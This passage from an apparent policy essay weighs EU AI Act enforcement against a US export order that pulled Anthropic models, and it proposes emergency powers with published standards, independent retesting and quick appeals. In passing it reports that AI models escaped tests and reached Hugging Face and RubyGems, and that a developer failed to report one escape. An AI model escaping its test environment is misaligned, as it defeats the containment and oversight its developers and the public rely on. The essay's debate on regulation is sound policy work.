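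By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the American order. The comparison is a little unfair to Europe, because the Commission was examining past accidents, not trying to stop an attack. It also has few people for the job. Its unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A larger staff and the power to issue temporary orders would let regulators act faster under a law of this kind without acting in secret.

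The Act's scope is a harder problem. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the models escaped. Soares quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, who describes the Act as "product legislation" built around ideas such as placing a product on the market. The Commission answers that a developer's duties begin with a model's large pre-training run and last until the model is retired. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the accidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

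Even if the Commission wins that argument, it can withdraw a model only from the European market, and the developer could keep using it in California. A similar American statute would not have this weakness, because it would reach most of the leading developers. A recall may also come too late to matter. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators might instead restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

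The Act also depends on companies reporting what went wrong. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. A published duty to report gives officials grounds to punish such a failure, but they can act only if they discover it.

### Emergency powers with limits

A middle position would put most AI safety rules in an ordinary published statute and keep security powers for emergencies. Several critics of the June order would accept something like this. AI Village, which helped draft the experts' open letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies but asks for a "more grounded and transparent process". Krikorian wants a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and an independent check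 on it.

Anthropic has published a similar position. Amodei proposes to require outside testing of models above a computing threshold for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with protection against political favouritism. When the export order arrived two days later, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

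The timing favours the company, because Amodei asked for this power before anyone used an export order against his models. But Anthropic also stands to gain from the rules it proposes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. A computing threshold would spare most small companies, but a rival growing towards the frontier would face testing costs that Anthropic can already afford. Amodei has also changed his position on slowing down. According to Abiri, he told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In September 2026 he published an essay arguing for a pause so that safety research could catch up. New evidence may have changed his mind, but a general slowdown would also suit a company already near the frontier.

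Anthropic's warning about the June standard deserves the same caution. The company predicted that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would practically stop new releases across the industry. It had just lost its best products, so it had a strong incentive to describe the consequences as dire. Its technical point is still plausible, because it had already said at launch that no developer could make safeguards perfect.

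Its critics and defenders have interests too. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, and Krikorian promotes open-source AI. R Street generally prefers light regulation, and its demand for consistency could have led the government to restrict more models. None of these writers could see all the officials' evidence. Their complaints about procedure are still convincing, because even if the danger was real, officials should have explained the order and allowed a challenge.

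A public standard would name the dangerous ability and require an assessment of how much a model adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Officials could still restrict a model within hours on reasonable suspicion, but the order would expire after a few weeks unless they produced stronger evidence. An independent laboratory would repeat the tests on the restricted model and its main competitors in the first few days. A judge would hear an appeal within about a week and have access to any secret evidence. Without that deadline, officials could again lift a ban before a judge had ruled on it.

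These limits would probably have changed what happened in June. Officials could easily discount Anthropic's own comparison with competing models, but if an outside laboratory had reached the same result, they would have had to restrict GPT-5.5 too, lift the order, or explain why Anthropic's models were more dangerous. If the laboratory did find a real difference, the government would have better grounds for keeping a model offline.

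Limits on formal orders would not stop officials from applying pressure in private. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so there was no order to appeal. RUSI argues that a shared standard would make such pressure easier for companies to resist, though it would not remove it. Congress could also require officials to record each request to delay or restrict a model and report it to a committee within a few days. Otherwise, officials could bypass the emergency procedure by telephoning the company.
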